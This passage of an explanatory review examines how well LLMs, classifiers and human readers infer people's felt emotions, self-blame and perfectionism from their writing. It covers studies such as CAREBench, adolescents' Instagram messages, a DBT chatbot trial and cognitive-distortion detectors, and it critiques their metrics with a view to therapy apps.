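Fewer studies have asked whether readers or software can identify what a writer felt. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the US and UK, who also listed the emotions they had felt. Five strangers read each of 500 accounts and guessed the writer's emotions, as did six language models. These included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much newer than the models Li and colleagues used.

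The newer models identified negative emotions better than the strangers did, with average F1 scores per account of 0.64 for Claude and 0.63 for GPT, against 0.56 for the strangers. They did worse on positive emotions, scoring 0.49 and 0.56 against the strangers' 0.62, though the models were about level with the strangers under other ways of averaging. The models often missed hope and gratitude. This could matter in therapy, because a summary that records a client's dread but omits their hope makes the client sound worse off.

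The models scored lower on negative emotions when they first described how the writer had probably seen the event, such as who was responsible or how much control the writer had, and then used that description to choose emotions. GPT-5.2's score fell by about 0.10. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning tended to use exaggerated emotional language, which may have made the labels less accurate.

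Emotions are easier to infer from these accounts than from client messages. A chatbot interviewed each person about the event and assembled the answers into a short narrative, which the person then corrected. The participants were all trying to explain what had happened, and they had no therapist they might want to reassure.

Models trained on observers' labels do less well when researchers test them on felt emotion. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how closely predictions matched people's own reports using the *concordance correlation coefficient* (CCC), which resembles an ordinary correlation but also falls when predictions are too high, too low or too bunched together. The CCC was about 0.3 for how pleasant or unpleasant people said they felt, and about 0 for how calm or stirred up they said they felt. The CCC for pleasantness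 rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people were talking about something personally significant. That is encouraging for therapy, where people often talk about such things, but the study tested speech rather than typed messages.

Researchers can also train models on writers' own ratings. A 2026 competition used essays that American service workers had written over several years, along with the writers' ratings of how pleasant and how intense their feelings were in each one. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes the system that came first overall. Its ranking doesn't show that its predictions were close to what the writers felt.

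### Predicting teenagers' answers from their messages

All these studies used short texts, and software might do much better with someone's whole correspondence. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Knowing* with 80 American adolescents from a larger study of depression and suicide risk. The participants donated their Instagram direct messages, about 2.4 million in all, and completed eight questionnaires about the past month. The researchers then used ten LLMs with 8 to 120 billion parameters to predict the participants' answers from the messages.

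Ding and colleagues had an archive of 2.4 million messages but gave the models only those from the 30 days before each questionnaire, to match the period it covered. Participants had written less than a third of the archive, and their friends and other contacts had written the rest.

Even a month of messages can be too much for a model to use well, so the researchers tried several ways of selecting evidence. Searching for everyday phrases instead of the questionnaire's wording improved results most consistently. For a question about sleep, for example, the software looked for messages saying that someone couldn't sleep because they kept doing something. This method raised the share of exactly correct answers by about three percentage points on average.

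The table shows the results for that method, averaged over the ten models. The guessing column shows how often a random choice among the available answers would be right. Closeness is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the largest possible error. Closeness and correlation describe predictions of a participant's overall score on a questionnaire, which the models made separately.

| Questionnaire | Exact answers by guessing | Exact answers by models | Closeness | Correlation |
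|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination on social media | 50% | 85% | 87% | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 20% | 75% | 92% | 0.27 |
| Talking about mental health | 20% | 38% | 82% | 0.38 |
| Problematic social media use | 20% | 34% | 74% | −0.23 |
| Support from friends and followers | 20% | 28% | 69% | −0.22 |
| Social media and sleep | 23% | 24% | 74% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 20% | 22% | 83% | −0.14 |
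| Belonging | 14% | 16% | 76% | 0.05 |

The high hit rates in the first two rows may be due in large part to answers that most participants shared. The discrimination questions are yes-or-no, and one asks about discrimination against participants because they or their family are from another country. The questions about peers include whether someone had impersonated the participant online. Most teenagers would probably answer "no" or "never" to these in any given month. If 85% of the answers about discrimination were "no", a program that always answered "no" would match the models without reading the messages. Ding and colleagues don't report how the participants answered or how well such a program would have done, so the hit rates alone are not evidence of skill.

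The correlations are better evidence, because a program that gives everyone the same answer cannot produce one. They suggest that the models picked up something about who had more bad experiences, who felt discriminated against and who talked more about mental health. But even the highest correlation, 0.38, accounts for only about 14% of the variation between participants. With about 80 participants, each correlation could be off by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so the negative ones are best read as showing no clear relation.

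### Close to the score, wrong about the person

The models' scores for comparing oneself with others were 83% close on average, but they did not show which participants did this more. For example, if four clients score 2, 3, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and software predicts 3.2, 3, 3 and 2.8, its average error is 0.6 out of a possible 4, which makes it 85% close. But it ranks the lowest-scoring client highest and the highest-scoring client lowest, and the correlation is −1.

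For belonging, the models' predictions were 76% close, but the models placed only 31% of participants in the correct quarter of the scale, where random choice would place 25%. This happens when predictions bunch around a typical value. For comparison with others, the predictions varied less than half as much as the participants' real scores.

A company could truthfully advertise software like this as "83% accurate", but the software would not help a therapist decide which of 30 clients to contact first. To do that, it would have to show which clients differ from the others, and by roughly how much.

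### Visible support and felt support

Ding and colleagues attribute the pattern to what is visible in messages. Blocking, insults and conversations about self-harm can all take place in the messages themselves, whereas belonging is a feeling that a model can only guess at from signs such as affectionate language.

The researchers analysed 204 of the models' written explanations to see where predictions went wrong, half from more accurate predictions and half from less accurate ones. Such explanations do not necessarily show what produced an answer. One model cited friends who had listened and offered practical help, and predicted a support score of 3.8 out of 4 for a participant who scored 0. Another classed several supportive exchanges as casual or as support that the participant had given, and predicted 0 for someone who scored 3.2. A third treated affectionate emojis and shared activities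 as proof of belonging, and predicted the maximum score of 7 for a participant who scored 2.

Models also made errors about visible events, mostly by misidentifying whose experience a message described. One model found several references to suicidal thoughts and predicted that the participant talked about mental health a great deal, but the participant's actual score was 0. The model had confused the participant's messages with replies to friends' disclosures.

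The division between visible events and private feelings is less tidy than in this explanation. The support questionnaire is largely a count of events, since it measures how often friends or followers posted or messaged participants in supportive ways rather than whether participants felt supported. The discrimination questionnaire does cover whether participants felt discriminated against, yet the models did comparatively well on it.

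The poor results for support may therefore have other causes. Friends may have offered help on another app, in a call or in a photo, none of which the models could see. Participants may have forgotten messages, or not seen "you'll be fine" as an attempt to help. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read the messages, so they could not tell which explanation applied in a given case. The models were also barely better than chance on belonging, which is a cleaner test because its questions are about feelings.

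Better searching does not solve this problem. The everyday phrases that improved most predictions made the overall support scores slightly less accurate. A search can find every message in which a friend offers help, but it can't find how the offer felt to the participant unless the participant wrote about it. Similarly, a therapy app's records can show that a coach replied within an hour and used warm words, but not that the client felt less alone.

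Software could at least leave such questions unanswered. The prompts allowed the models to give no answer when they had too little evidence, but several treated missing evidence as evidence of absence. One model found no message linking social media to anxiety or to avoiding other activities, so it predicted a score of 0 for problematic use, although the participant had scored 3.33 out of 4.

### When text improves more than mood

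Companies often want to use what people type to measure whether they feel better after using a chatbot. In a small trial that measured both text and mood, Ye, Chen and colleagues (*GenAI-DBT*, 2026) randomly assigned 45 university students to one of three ways of learning mindfulness over 30 days. One group used web pages, another also had a general chatbot, and the third had a chatbot that coached them in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment that teaches people to handle strong emotions. Forty-two students finished.

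The students rated their mood before and after practice by choosing one of five emojis, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 10. For the two chatbot groups, a classifier also scored the sentiment of each student's first and last messages in a session from 0 to 10.

| Average change during a session | DBT chatbot | General chatbot | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the student's messages | +4.28 | +1.59 | 0.02 |
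| Mood reported by the student | +0.61 | +0.14 | 0.23 |

A p-value of 0.02 means that a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the two chatbots had the same effect. By that standard, the DBT chatbot clearly improved the students' language more than the other chatbot did, but there was no such clear difference in their reported mood.

Two people scored 68 of the messages without seeing the classifier's results, and its scores agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other, so the classifier had not simply misread the messages. The structure of the conversation is a more likely explanation. The DBT chatbot asked students about their situation, guided them through a skill and gave feedback. Someone who follows those steps will often begin with a problem and end with a finished exercise, so the last message will sound more positive than the first even if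 the person's mood is the same. Comparing only the first and last messages maximizes this difference. The same pattern could explain the improvement that Grow Therapy sees in its clients' language.

The DBT chatbot may still have improved mood. Reported mood also rose more in that group, and a comparison of 14 students with 13 could easily miss a real difference. Neighbouring emojis were 2.5 points apart, too coarse a scale to register a slight improvement. Ye and colleagues also analysed text and mood separately, so it remains unknown whether students felt better after the sessions in which their text improved most. Checking this would be the most direct test of whether sentiment can stand in for mood.

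### Self-report is fallible too

All of these studies treat people's own reports as the standard, and a defender of text analysis could object that the reports are inaccurate. Many people misread the instructions of the PHQ, as the first section described. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) add in *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* that people forget, give answers that make them look good, and differ in how well they can name what they feel. Reporting a feeling can also change it. A client who writes a cheerful message to reassure a therapist may choose a cheerful emoji for the same reason.

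The objection is strongest for facts about behaviour. If a teenager says they never message late at night and the log shows messages at 3 a.m., the log is probably accurate. The objection is much weaker for feelings. If a client says a friend's reply didn't help, warm words in the reply don't make the client wrong, because the question was how it felt to the client. A report of a feeling can be dishonest, hasty or badly worded, but there is no other record of the feeling that could prove it wrong.

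Messages and self-reports are therefore useful for different things. Messages preserve what people wrote, to whom and when, including details they would not remember at the next appointment. A mood rating made at the time can show that someone felt relieved while writing a furious message, or did not feel cheerful while writing a cheerful one. People also need a way to describe mixed feelings. Singh and colleagues built an app that let 33 people log emotions with a quick scale, a written reflection or a chat with an LLM, because a scale that suits a simple mood may not suit sadness mixed with anger. A therapist can add knowledge that neither source contains, such as that a particular client always jokes when frightened.

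When the sources disagree, the disagreement is worth raising. If the client who wrote "Much better week, honestly!" chose the saddest emoji that evening, software that averaged the two would report a middling mood, which the client may not have felt at all. Ding and colleagues suggest that software should instead present what it observed, state what remains unknown and ask the person about it. Here, the therapist might mention both the message and the emoji and ask what the week had been like. Ding and colleagues have not yet tested whether this design gives a more accurate picture.

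## Self-blame and self-criticism

People use phrases like "my fault" both to admit an ordinary mistake and to condemn themselves, so these phrases are hard to interpret. Self-blame still looks easier to find in text than most emotions, because clients who think something is their own fault will often say so, while those who feel guilty may never mention it.

### Blame, responsibility, guilt and shame

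Suppose a client overslept and left a friend waiting at the airport. The client could write about it in several ways.

| Term | Meaning | What the client might write |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting responsibility | Acknowledging one's actual part in what happened | "I forgot to set an alarm, so I paid for her taxi" |
| Self-blame | Judging that something bad is one's own fault, whether or not it is | "It's my fault her whole weekend was ruined" |
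| Guilt | Feeling bad about something one did | "I feel awful about leaving her there" |
| Shame | Feeling bad about the kind of person one is | "I can't look any of them in the eye" |
| Self-criticism | Judging one's behaviour, thoughts, feelings or whole self negatively | "I'm so careless" |

A message may not contain the facts needed to distinguish self-blame from accepting responsibility. If a client writes "I ruined my friend's weekend," the reader may not know whether the weekend really was ruined. Clients can also criticize themselves without taking the blame for an event, as in "I'm boring."

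Self-blame suggests guilt or shame, but is a poor guide to which one a person feels. In *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text*, Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues (2020) had annotators judge 143 short descriptions of events for each emotion. The annotators saw the writer as responsible most often in descriptions of guilt and shame, and least often in those of anger.

Questionnaires can also blur self-blame and self-criticism. *Demonstrating mood repair with a situation-based measure of self-compassion and self-criticism* (Falconer, King and Brewin, 2015) used a nine-item scale that mixes self-criticism (not living up to one's own standards) with self-blame ("My misfortunes have resulted mainly from the mistakes I've made"), so two people can get the same total for different reasons.

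### Correcting oneself and attacking oneself

The psychologist Paul Gilbert distinguishes two kinds of self-criticism. In *self-correction*, people criticise something they did as a mistake, as in "I should have checked the date, I'll use a calendar." In *self-attack*, they turn on themselves with hostility, as in "I'm pathetic." *The inner critical voice among university students and patients with depression* (Werner-Riccetti, Tibubos and colleagues, 2025) describes self-attack as the more harmful of the two. Gilbert developed compassion-focused therapy, which helps people move from self-attack to self-correction. Software that labels both as "self-critical" would miss this change.

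Self-criticism can also be a passing state or a lasting trait, and the two are only loosely related. Falconer and colleagues asked 413 people to imagine small mishaps, such as losing a £20 note or turning the white laundry pink, and to rate how harshly they would react to themselves. These ratings correlated at 0.26 with a scale of trait self-criticism, so the trait accounted for about 7% of the variation in them. Reactions to serious failures might follow the trait more closely, but one harsh remark about a small mishap is weak evidence that someone is generally self-critical.

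In the same study, people who said they would be harsh on themselves were about as likely as others to say they would also reassure themselves (the correlation was 0.03). A single sentiment score would therefore not show that a client does both.

### What each cue can support

| Cue | Claim it can support | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| "My fault" | The text expresses responsibility, and perhaps blame | Politeness; a plain statement of fact |
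| "I should have…" | The text expresses regret about an action | Planning for next time; hindsight without much feeling |
| An insult ("I'm such an idiot") | The text expresses self-criticism, possibly an attack | A joke; a habitual phrase |
| A cause in one's character ("because I'm lazy") | The text expresses a belief that the cause is part of the writer | Repeating what someone else said; fishing for reassurance |
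| The same kind of cause for many different events | The writer tends to explain events this way, which is a claim about a trait | A run of events that had the same real cause |

The first four cues are evidence of what a text expresses, but only weak evidence of what the client felt. None of the five is enough to support a claim about a disorder.

### Scoring explanations by hand

The idea of scoring people's explanations predates the software that now does it. In 1978, the psychologist Lyn Abramson and colleagues proposed that people are more vulnerable to depression if they habitually attribute bad events to causes that are *internal* (to do with themselves), *stable* (likely to last) and *global* (affecting much of their life). Researchers then developed Content Analysis of Verbatim Explanations (CAVE), a method for finding this habit in ordinary speech and writing. It let them study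 people who could not fill in a questionnaire, including those who had left only letters or speeches.

In *The explanatory style scoring manual*, Smith (1992) describes a method in which a researcher picks out each event for which the person gives a cause, and raters then score each cause from 1 to 7 for how internal, stable and global it is.

In the Thursday message, the event is the missed deadline and the cause is "should've started earlier". A rater might give the cause 7 for internal, 2 for global, and 3 for stable, since the client could start earlier next time. If the client had written "I can't do anything right", all three scores would be high. A rater could give only the internal score from "my fault" alone.

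The manual recommends at least four explained events per person. With fewer, the scores may reflect the events themselves rather than how the person tends to explain things. Someone who has just caused a car crash will give an internal cause for it whatever their usual style. The Thursday message explains only one event, so even a careful human rater could not infer the client's style from it.

*Examining a brief web and longitudinal app-based intervention* (2024) used the same three dimensions to sort negative thoughts that people had typed to Wysa's chatbot, and to see whether the explanations changed when users reworded those thoughts.

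Software can also learn the categories from examples. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 42,000 examples for this purpose. The events came from existing collections of real-world data, but an LLM wrote the explanations to match an attributional style the researchers had chosen. Three experts labelled 1,000 of the examples, and their majority label matched the dataset's label 91% of the time (a kappa of 0.89).

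That is far better agreement than raters usually reach on emotions, but the task was easier. An LLM told to write an internal explanation will usually write an obvious one, and the researchers filtered out inconsistent examples. Real clients give partial or conflicting reasons. The labels also can't be checked against self-reports, because no person held the beliefs in these explanations.

### Checking explanations against questionnaires

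*A paper-and-pencil questionnaire outperforms GPT for measuring cognitive vulnerability to depression* (Stallman and Haeffel, 2025) came closer to testing software against what people believe. It used data from 930 American students who had imagined 12 bad events, such as failing an exam, and written down what they thought would have caused each one. The students had also rated how lasting and far-reaching each cause was, what else it might lead to and what the event meant for their self-worth. They reported their depressive symptoms then and again between four weeks and six months later.

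The researchers tried 30 prompts on OpenAI's GPT models, mainly GPT-4. Most prompts asked for a risk score based on the written explanations. Only two produced scores that predicted changes in symptoms, and one of these failed when they reran it. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results from 30 useless prompts, on average.

The students' own ratings did predict changes in symptoms, but they explained less than one percentage point of the variation in later symptoms beyond the 37% explained by earlier symptoms. The test was therefore hard for any method. It also used healthy students, imagined events and a model that is now old.

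Stallman and Haeffel's explanation for the failure matters more for therapy messages than the scores do. They suggest that students could write equally negative explanations and still disagree about whether the cause could change. Two students might both write "I didn't study enough", one planning to study more next time and the other believing they will never manage it. Even a better model could not detect this difference if neither student wrote it down.

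The questionnaire score also leaves out whether the person sees the cause as internal. It follows a later version of the theory, in which the risk comes from seeing a cause as lasting and far-reaching, expecting further bad effects, and taking the event as proof that one is worthless. On this view, saying "my fault" is not by itself a warning sign.

### Guessing who caused an event

No published study appears to have compared software ratings of self-blame in therapy messages with clients' own ratings. Researchers have made similar comparisons for other traits. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues found that LLM scores for the Big Five personality traits converged with people's own scores (*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*). Okano, Kawahara and Nomura (2025) used BERT to score self-compassion from free-text answers (*Advancing Psychological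 Assessment*).

The closest evidence on blame concerns responsibility. In Bagdon and colleagues' study, social media users rated from 1 to 5 how far their own behaviour had caused the event behind each post. Readers and models then estimated these ratings. The table shows the root mean square error of the estimates, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Source of the guess | Typical error |
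|---|---|
| Model trained on other posts | 1.19 |
| Average of three readers | 1.28 |
| The overall average, guessed for every post | 1.32 |
| LLM with 8 billion parameters | 1.45 |
| One reader | 1.50 |

Both a single reader and the LLM had larger errors than a program that gave the same answer every time, though a reader who overestimates everyone's responsibility could still rank people fairly well. As with emotions, readers did better when they understood the event, with an error of 1.29 in the quarter of cases they understood best and 1.70 in the quarter they understood worst.

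*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) reports a similar test on 1,200 descriptions of emotional events. GPT-4's error on the same question was 1.34, slightly lower than human readers' 1.45. Both did worse on short texts, and accuracy levelled off only at around 400 to 500 characters, whereas the Thursday message has 103.

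In this study, GPT-4's error on personal responsibility rose from 1.03 to 2.26 when it was also asked to name the writer's emotion, with each figure based on a majority vote of five answers. Its error on most other ratings changed much less. GPT-4 had to return its ratings as a bare list in a fixed order, so it may have put some of them in the wrong place. An app that asks for many readings in one prompt could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

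In both studies, participants rated who caused an event, which could be a good one. Someone who trained hard and won a race would also give themselves the top rating, so these ratings measure responsibility, not blame.

### Voicing the inner critic

Werner-Riccetti and colleagues studied self-criticism more directly by having people criticize themselves aloud. Their participants were 184 German university students and 45 inpatients with depression. Everyone first tried to solve long anagrams, some impossible, with ten seconds for each. They then read on a screen that they had solved only 17% and were below average, and an assistant remarked that this was "not so good".

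A psychologist next asked each participant to move to another chair, play their "inner critic" and criticise themselves for three minutes, speaking to the chair they had just left. The researchers transcribed the recordings, counted words with the German version of LIWC, and compared the counts with questionnaire scores for trait self-criticism, self-compassion and depressive symptoms.

The statistically significant correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.39 in size. The researchers tested 72 combinations of word category, questionnaire and group, and 21 passed the 5% threshold, compared with about four expected by chance. The links are therefore probably real, but they are weak. The table shows the main correlations with trait self-criticism, with significant ones in bold.

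| Word category | Everyone | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" (singular) | **0.24** | **0.21** | 0.22 |
| Positive emotion words | **−0.24** | **−0.22** | −0.13 |
| Negative emotion words | 0.13 | −0.07 | **0.33** |
| Anxiety words | **0.15** | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Total number of words | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Negative emotion words, the most obvious cue, were related to self-criticism only among patients. With 45 patients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.57. Age and patient status explained 17% of the variation in self-criticism, and adding all the word categories raised this only to 20%. Only the "you" category clearly contributed.

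This cue is unlikely to carry over to an app. Participants said "you" because the researchers had told them to address themselves that way, as in "You should have concentrated more". In a message to a therapist, "you" usually means the therapist. German also has a separate word for the singular "you", which English lacks. The participants were speaking right after a staged failure and had been told to be critical. A client typing a message has no such instructions and may prefer to hide their self-criticism.

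### When the cues mislead

A client might write, "I looked at my phone and hit a cyclist. It's my fault he can't walk." The label "self-blame" fits the text, but the client may also be right. Questionnaires have the same problem. *Associations between higher exposure to potentially morally injurious events* (2025) measured self-blame after trauma with items such as "The event happened because of the way I acted". This client would have to agree with that item, so even software that perfectly reproduced the questionnaire's scores could not show whether the blame was excessive.

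This matters if an app also tries to help. Zhou and colleagues trained LLMs to reword explanations so that causes become external, temporary and specific. Such rewording could comfort someone who blames a lack of talent for not getting a raise, but it would be wrong to suggest to the driver that the road was at fault. A therapist could instead accept that the driver caused the crash and question the belief that it makes them worthless.

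Apologies cause the opposite error. "Sorry for the slow reply, my fault!" probably expresses no self-blame, though it contains two common cues of it. Some apologies are much more serious. *MentalGLM Series* (2024) includes a Chinese social media post in which the writer apologises to their parents, labelled "Blaming oneself". The label seems right because the writer goes on to say "I ruined myself", not because of the word "sorry".

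The most dangerous mistake is treating an abuser's accusation as insight when a client repeats it. A client might write, "I know I wind him up. If I'd kept quiet he wouldn't have hit me." A summary could turn this into "client recognises her role in conflicts". Software can often identify quoted speech in a sentence like "he says I make him do it", but this client doesn't attribute the accusation to him. Werner-Riccetti and colleagues describe a theory of how this can happen, in which people who face harsh criticism or abuse come to direct the same criticism at themselves.

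Recording responsibility separately for each person would help a little. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) takes this approach and argues that a single label for a whole text is a simplification. For the client above, the output could show that she claims responsibility and that her partner hit her. The therapist needs to know about the violence first, because it concerns her safety.

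The Thursday message is a milder case. The client accepts the fault and names something they could do differently, which fits self-correction. They don't insult themselves, and they don't blame their character unless "again" means "as always". But they may be using "lol" to cover a harsher thought. A therapist could ask what went through the client's mind when the deadline passed, because the message would fit either "I need to start on Mondays" or "I'm useless".

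## Perfectionism and rigid thinking

A client who writes "should've started earlier" may have missed an ordinary deadline or fallen short of a standard that nobody could meet. A therapist might suspect perfectionism in the second case. But perfectionism is a trait, and software mostly detects a rigid thought in a single piece of text.

### High standards and fear of mistakes

Psychologists usually divide perfectionism into *perfectionistic strivings*, the pursuit of excessively high personal standards, and *perfectionistic concerns*, worries about the consequences of falling short. Haussmann, Schilling and colleagues (2026) measured both in *What Role Do Perfectionism and Cognitive Pre-Sleep Arousal Play in the Link*, using 20 items from the Frost Multidimensional Perfectionism Scale, each rated from 1 to 5.

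| Part | Items | What a sample item is about |
|---|---|---|
| Strivings | 7 on personal standards | Ending up "a second-rate person" without the highest standards |
| Concerns | 9 on mistakes | "If I fail at work/school, I am a failure as a person" |
| Concerns | 4 on doubts about one's actions | Feeling that even careful work is "not quite right" |

A client can be high on one part and low on the other. An amateur pianist, for example, might practise for hours but laugh off wrong notes at the concert. The two parts overlap somewhat, since the sample item for strivings also contains a fear. They are even harder to tell apart in messages, where "I redid the slides four times" could come from ambition or doubt.

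Lying awake over work is a weak sign of perfectionism, though many people would take it as one. Haussmann and colleagues followed 88 German students for two weeks with fitness trackers and daily diaries, and neither part of perfectionism predicted how long or how well they slept. The students did sleep less, and less well, after more stressful days.

### From one missed standard to a trait

Suppose a client writes, "Got 92% and all I can think about is the other 8%." This closely fits perfectionistic concerns, but it could also come from a student who needed 95% to keep a scholarship, or from one who is usually relaxed about marks and had a bad day.

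People's behaviour varies a great deal around their average. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies in which people repeatedly rated how they had behaved in the previous half hour. The same person's ratings differed more from one moment to the next than people differed from each other. Traits still predicted each person's average.

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that lasting differences between people accounted for between 29% (extraversion) and 56% (agreeableness) of the variation in momentary ratings of the Big Five traits. If perfectionistic behaviour fell in the same range, a standard formula implies that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging about 10 occasions at the low end and 4 at the high end. These figures are optimistic for messages, because they assume that the software reads each message correctly and that the occasions are independent,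 although ten messages about the same exam are closer to one occasion than to ten.

Better evidence might look like this, from one invented client over six weeks:

- In week 1, the client spends an hour rewriting a two-line email.
- In week 3, the client drops a running plan after one slow run.
- In week 4, the boss praises a report, and the client writes only about its one typo.
- In week 6, the client cancels a dinner because the flat isn't clean enough.

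The four events come from different parts of life, the client set the standard each time, and one was a success. A therapist would still want to know about the times the client handed in something rough and felt fine. Software that searches for signs of perfectionism will miss those times unless someone tells it to look for them. The four events also do not show how this client compares with other people, many of whom rewrite emails too. The 20 items were designed for that comparison and take a few minutes to answer.

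### The nearest thing software detects

*Cognitive distortions* are habits of negatively biased or illogical thinking. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), people learn to notice and question them. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck described several in 1963, and David Burns later popularised a list of ten.

Two cognitive distortions come close to perfectionism. A *"should" statement* expresses a rigid expectation of how oneself or others ought to behave, such as "I should always be calm." *All-or-nothing thinking* means seeing only extremes, as in "If I'm not the best, I'm a total failure." Someone who typed out the Frost perfectionism scale's item about failing at work would probably get the all-or-nothing label.

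Cognitive distortions and perfectionism overlap only partly. "My sister should call more" may be a "should" statement, but it concerns the sister's behaviour, not the client's own standards. A perfectionist could also easily write "redoing the slides again tonight", which contains no distortion.

Researchers also disagree about which distortions to look for. *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* (Sage, Keppens and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reviewed 38 studies and found that their lists of distortions varied in length, used different names for the same pattern, and sometimes gave different definitions. Two apps could therefore label the same message differently and both be correct by their own lists.

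### Building a detector

The simplest detectors of distorted thinking are phrase lists. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* used 241 expressions of one to five words, vetted by CBT experts, for 12 types of distortion. "Never" counts towards all-or-nothing thinking and "I am a" towards labelling, which means reducing a person to one trait, so "I've never been to Spain" and "I am a nurse" both contain markers of distortion. Such a list may pick up differences between large groups of texts, but it works poorly on a single message.

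Most later detectors learn from labelled examples. *Automated Detection of Cognitive Distortions in Text Exchanges Between Clinicians and People* (Tauscher, Lybarger and colleagues, 2022) used 7,354 text messages that 39 clients sent to clinicians during a 12-week programme. Two clinically trained raters wrote a guide to five distortions, practised on three clients' messages and settled their disagreements. They then both labelled 2,318 messages to measure how well they agreed, and split the rest between them, so most of the labels are one person's judgement.

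The researchers trained a BERT classifier on these labels. The table compares its F1 with the F1 between the two raters.

| Label | Messages with the label | Raters with each other | BERT with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any distortion | 1,793 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Catastrophising | 1,092 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mental filtering (seeing only the negative) | 632 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Jumping to conclusions | 594 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
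| Overgeneralising | 263 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| "Should" statements | 192 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Tauscher and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier performs comparably to clinicians holds for the top row of the table, but on "should" statements, the label most relevant to perfectionism, it did half as well as a second rater. With precision and recall both at 0.20, four of every five marks would be wrong and the classifier would miss four of every five real cases. Even these scores may be too high, because the same client's messages could appear in both the training and the test data, whereas a new client's habits of phrasing would be unfamiliar to the classifier.

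The low score is surprising, because "should" statements have an obvious cue and detectors often find them in cleaner text. In a 2025 study of ten distortions, *Linking Language-based Distortion Detection to Mental Health Outcomes*, Varadarajan, Lahnala and colleagues got their best F1, 0.70, on "should" statements. They trained and tested on short passages that annotators had marked as distorted, along with some undistorted sentences. Real messages contain few rigid "shoulds" among many ordinary ones.

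Much training text is even tidier because it wasn't written by clients. *Automated detection and classification of cognitive distortions* (Zakreva-Prykolota, De Prisco and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish detector built from 1,509 pairs of distorted and alternative thoughts written by clinical psychologists. Filtering can also make real text tidier. *Automatic Detection and Classification of Cognitive Distortions in Mental Health Text* (2019) used journal entries labelled by four trained psychology students, and kept only passages in which a majority had found a distortion. Sage and colleagues warn that such rules remove borderline cases, which are the most typical of real life.

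*Empowering Psychotherapy with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a prompt that makes an LLM separate facts from thoughts, look for reasoning for and against the thoughts, and only then name a distortion. One patient had no close friends and suspected that their own personality drove people away. GPT-4 classified the lack of friends as a fact and the explanation as a thought. It found no concrete evidence from the patient for the explanation, and identified possible overgeneralisation and undue self-blame.

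A therapist could use the separation of facts from thoughts even if they disagreed with the label. The step about evidence is weak because people often leave evidence out of short messages, and a belief stated without support may still be true. *CBT-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs recited CBT knowledge well but fell short at analysing how patients think, though newer models may have narrowed the gap.

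### How far raters agree

Sage and colleagues collected the agreement figures that researchers had published for their datasets. Most are versions of kappa.

| Texts | What raters decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' text messages to therapists | Distorted or not | 0.53 |
| Posts on Koko, a peer-support service | Which of 15 types | 0.61 |
| Social media posts | Which type | 0.82 |
| Crowd-sourced texts (two datasets) | Which type | 0.36 and 0.67 |
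| Videos of therapy, some staged | Distorted or not | 0.83 |
| Questions sent to therapists online | Which of 10 types | 34% (not corrected for chance) |

Tauscher and colleagues report a kappa of 0.51, or moderate agreement, between two raters who read messages from the same texting programme as the first row. Both raters were clinically trained, and they had written the guide together and practised using it. The other rows are hard to compare with this one because the researchers used different lists, statistics and rules for choosing texts. High agreement may simply mean that the examples were easy.

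Missing context explains some of the disagreement. In *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content*, people read a guide of under 250 words and then estimated the probability that tweets were distorted, because some tweets could not be judged definitively without more context. They still got about 79% right, so the basic idea is easy to learn. Sage and colleagues cite a study of therapy texts in which giving a software detector earlier messages as context raised its F1 from 0.68 to 0.73.

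### Five identical answers

An LLM that always gives the same answer may look like an improvement on human raters who disagree. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2026) tested this on 2,530 questions that people had sent to therapists online. They ran GPT-4 and GPT-4o five times on each question, with two prompts and two randomness settings, and kept labels that appeared in at least four of the five runs.

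GPT-4's runs agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78 at the lower randomness setting, while GPT-4o's runs at the higher setting had a kappa between 0.52 and 0.54. Classifiers trained on the LLM labels also scored higher than classifiers trained on the original human labels. For example, F1 for the main distortion was 0.56 with GPT-4's labels from the lower setting and 0.38 with the human labels.

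Neither result shows that the labels are right. The runs come from the same model, so they share its errors. If a model labelled every "should" as a distortion, all five runs would repeat the same mistakes. Sharma and colleagues tested each classifier against labels from the same source as its training labels. The classifiers scored better because consistent labels are easier to learn, whether or not they are correct.

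In one of the paper's examples, a mother wrote that her five-year-old daughter had reported hearing voices. With one of the prompts and the lower randomness setting, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each gave the same answer in all five runs, but their answers differed. GPT-4 labelled the mother's message "personalisation" (taking undue responsibility), while GPT-4o found no distortion.

The researchers then asked three psychology experts, one of them a co-author, to judge 101 questions on which GPT-4 and the human labels differed. The experts saw both labels without knowing which came from GPT-4. Their choices split almost evenly, and their agreement with each other was only 0.20. One expert rejected both answers in 45% of cases. The comparison therefore did not show which labels were better.

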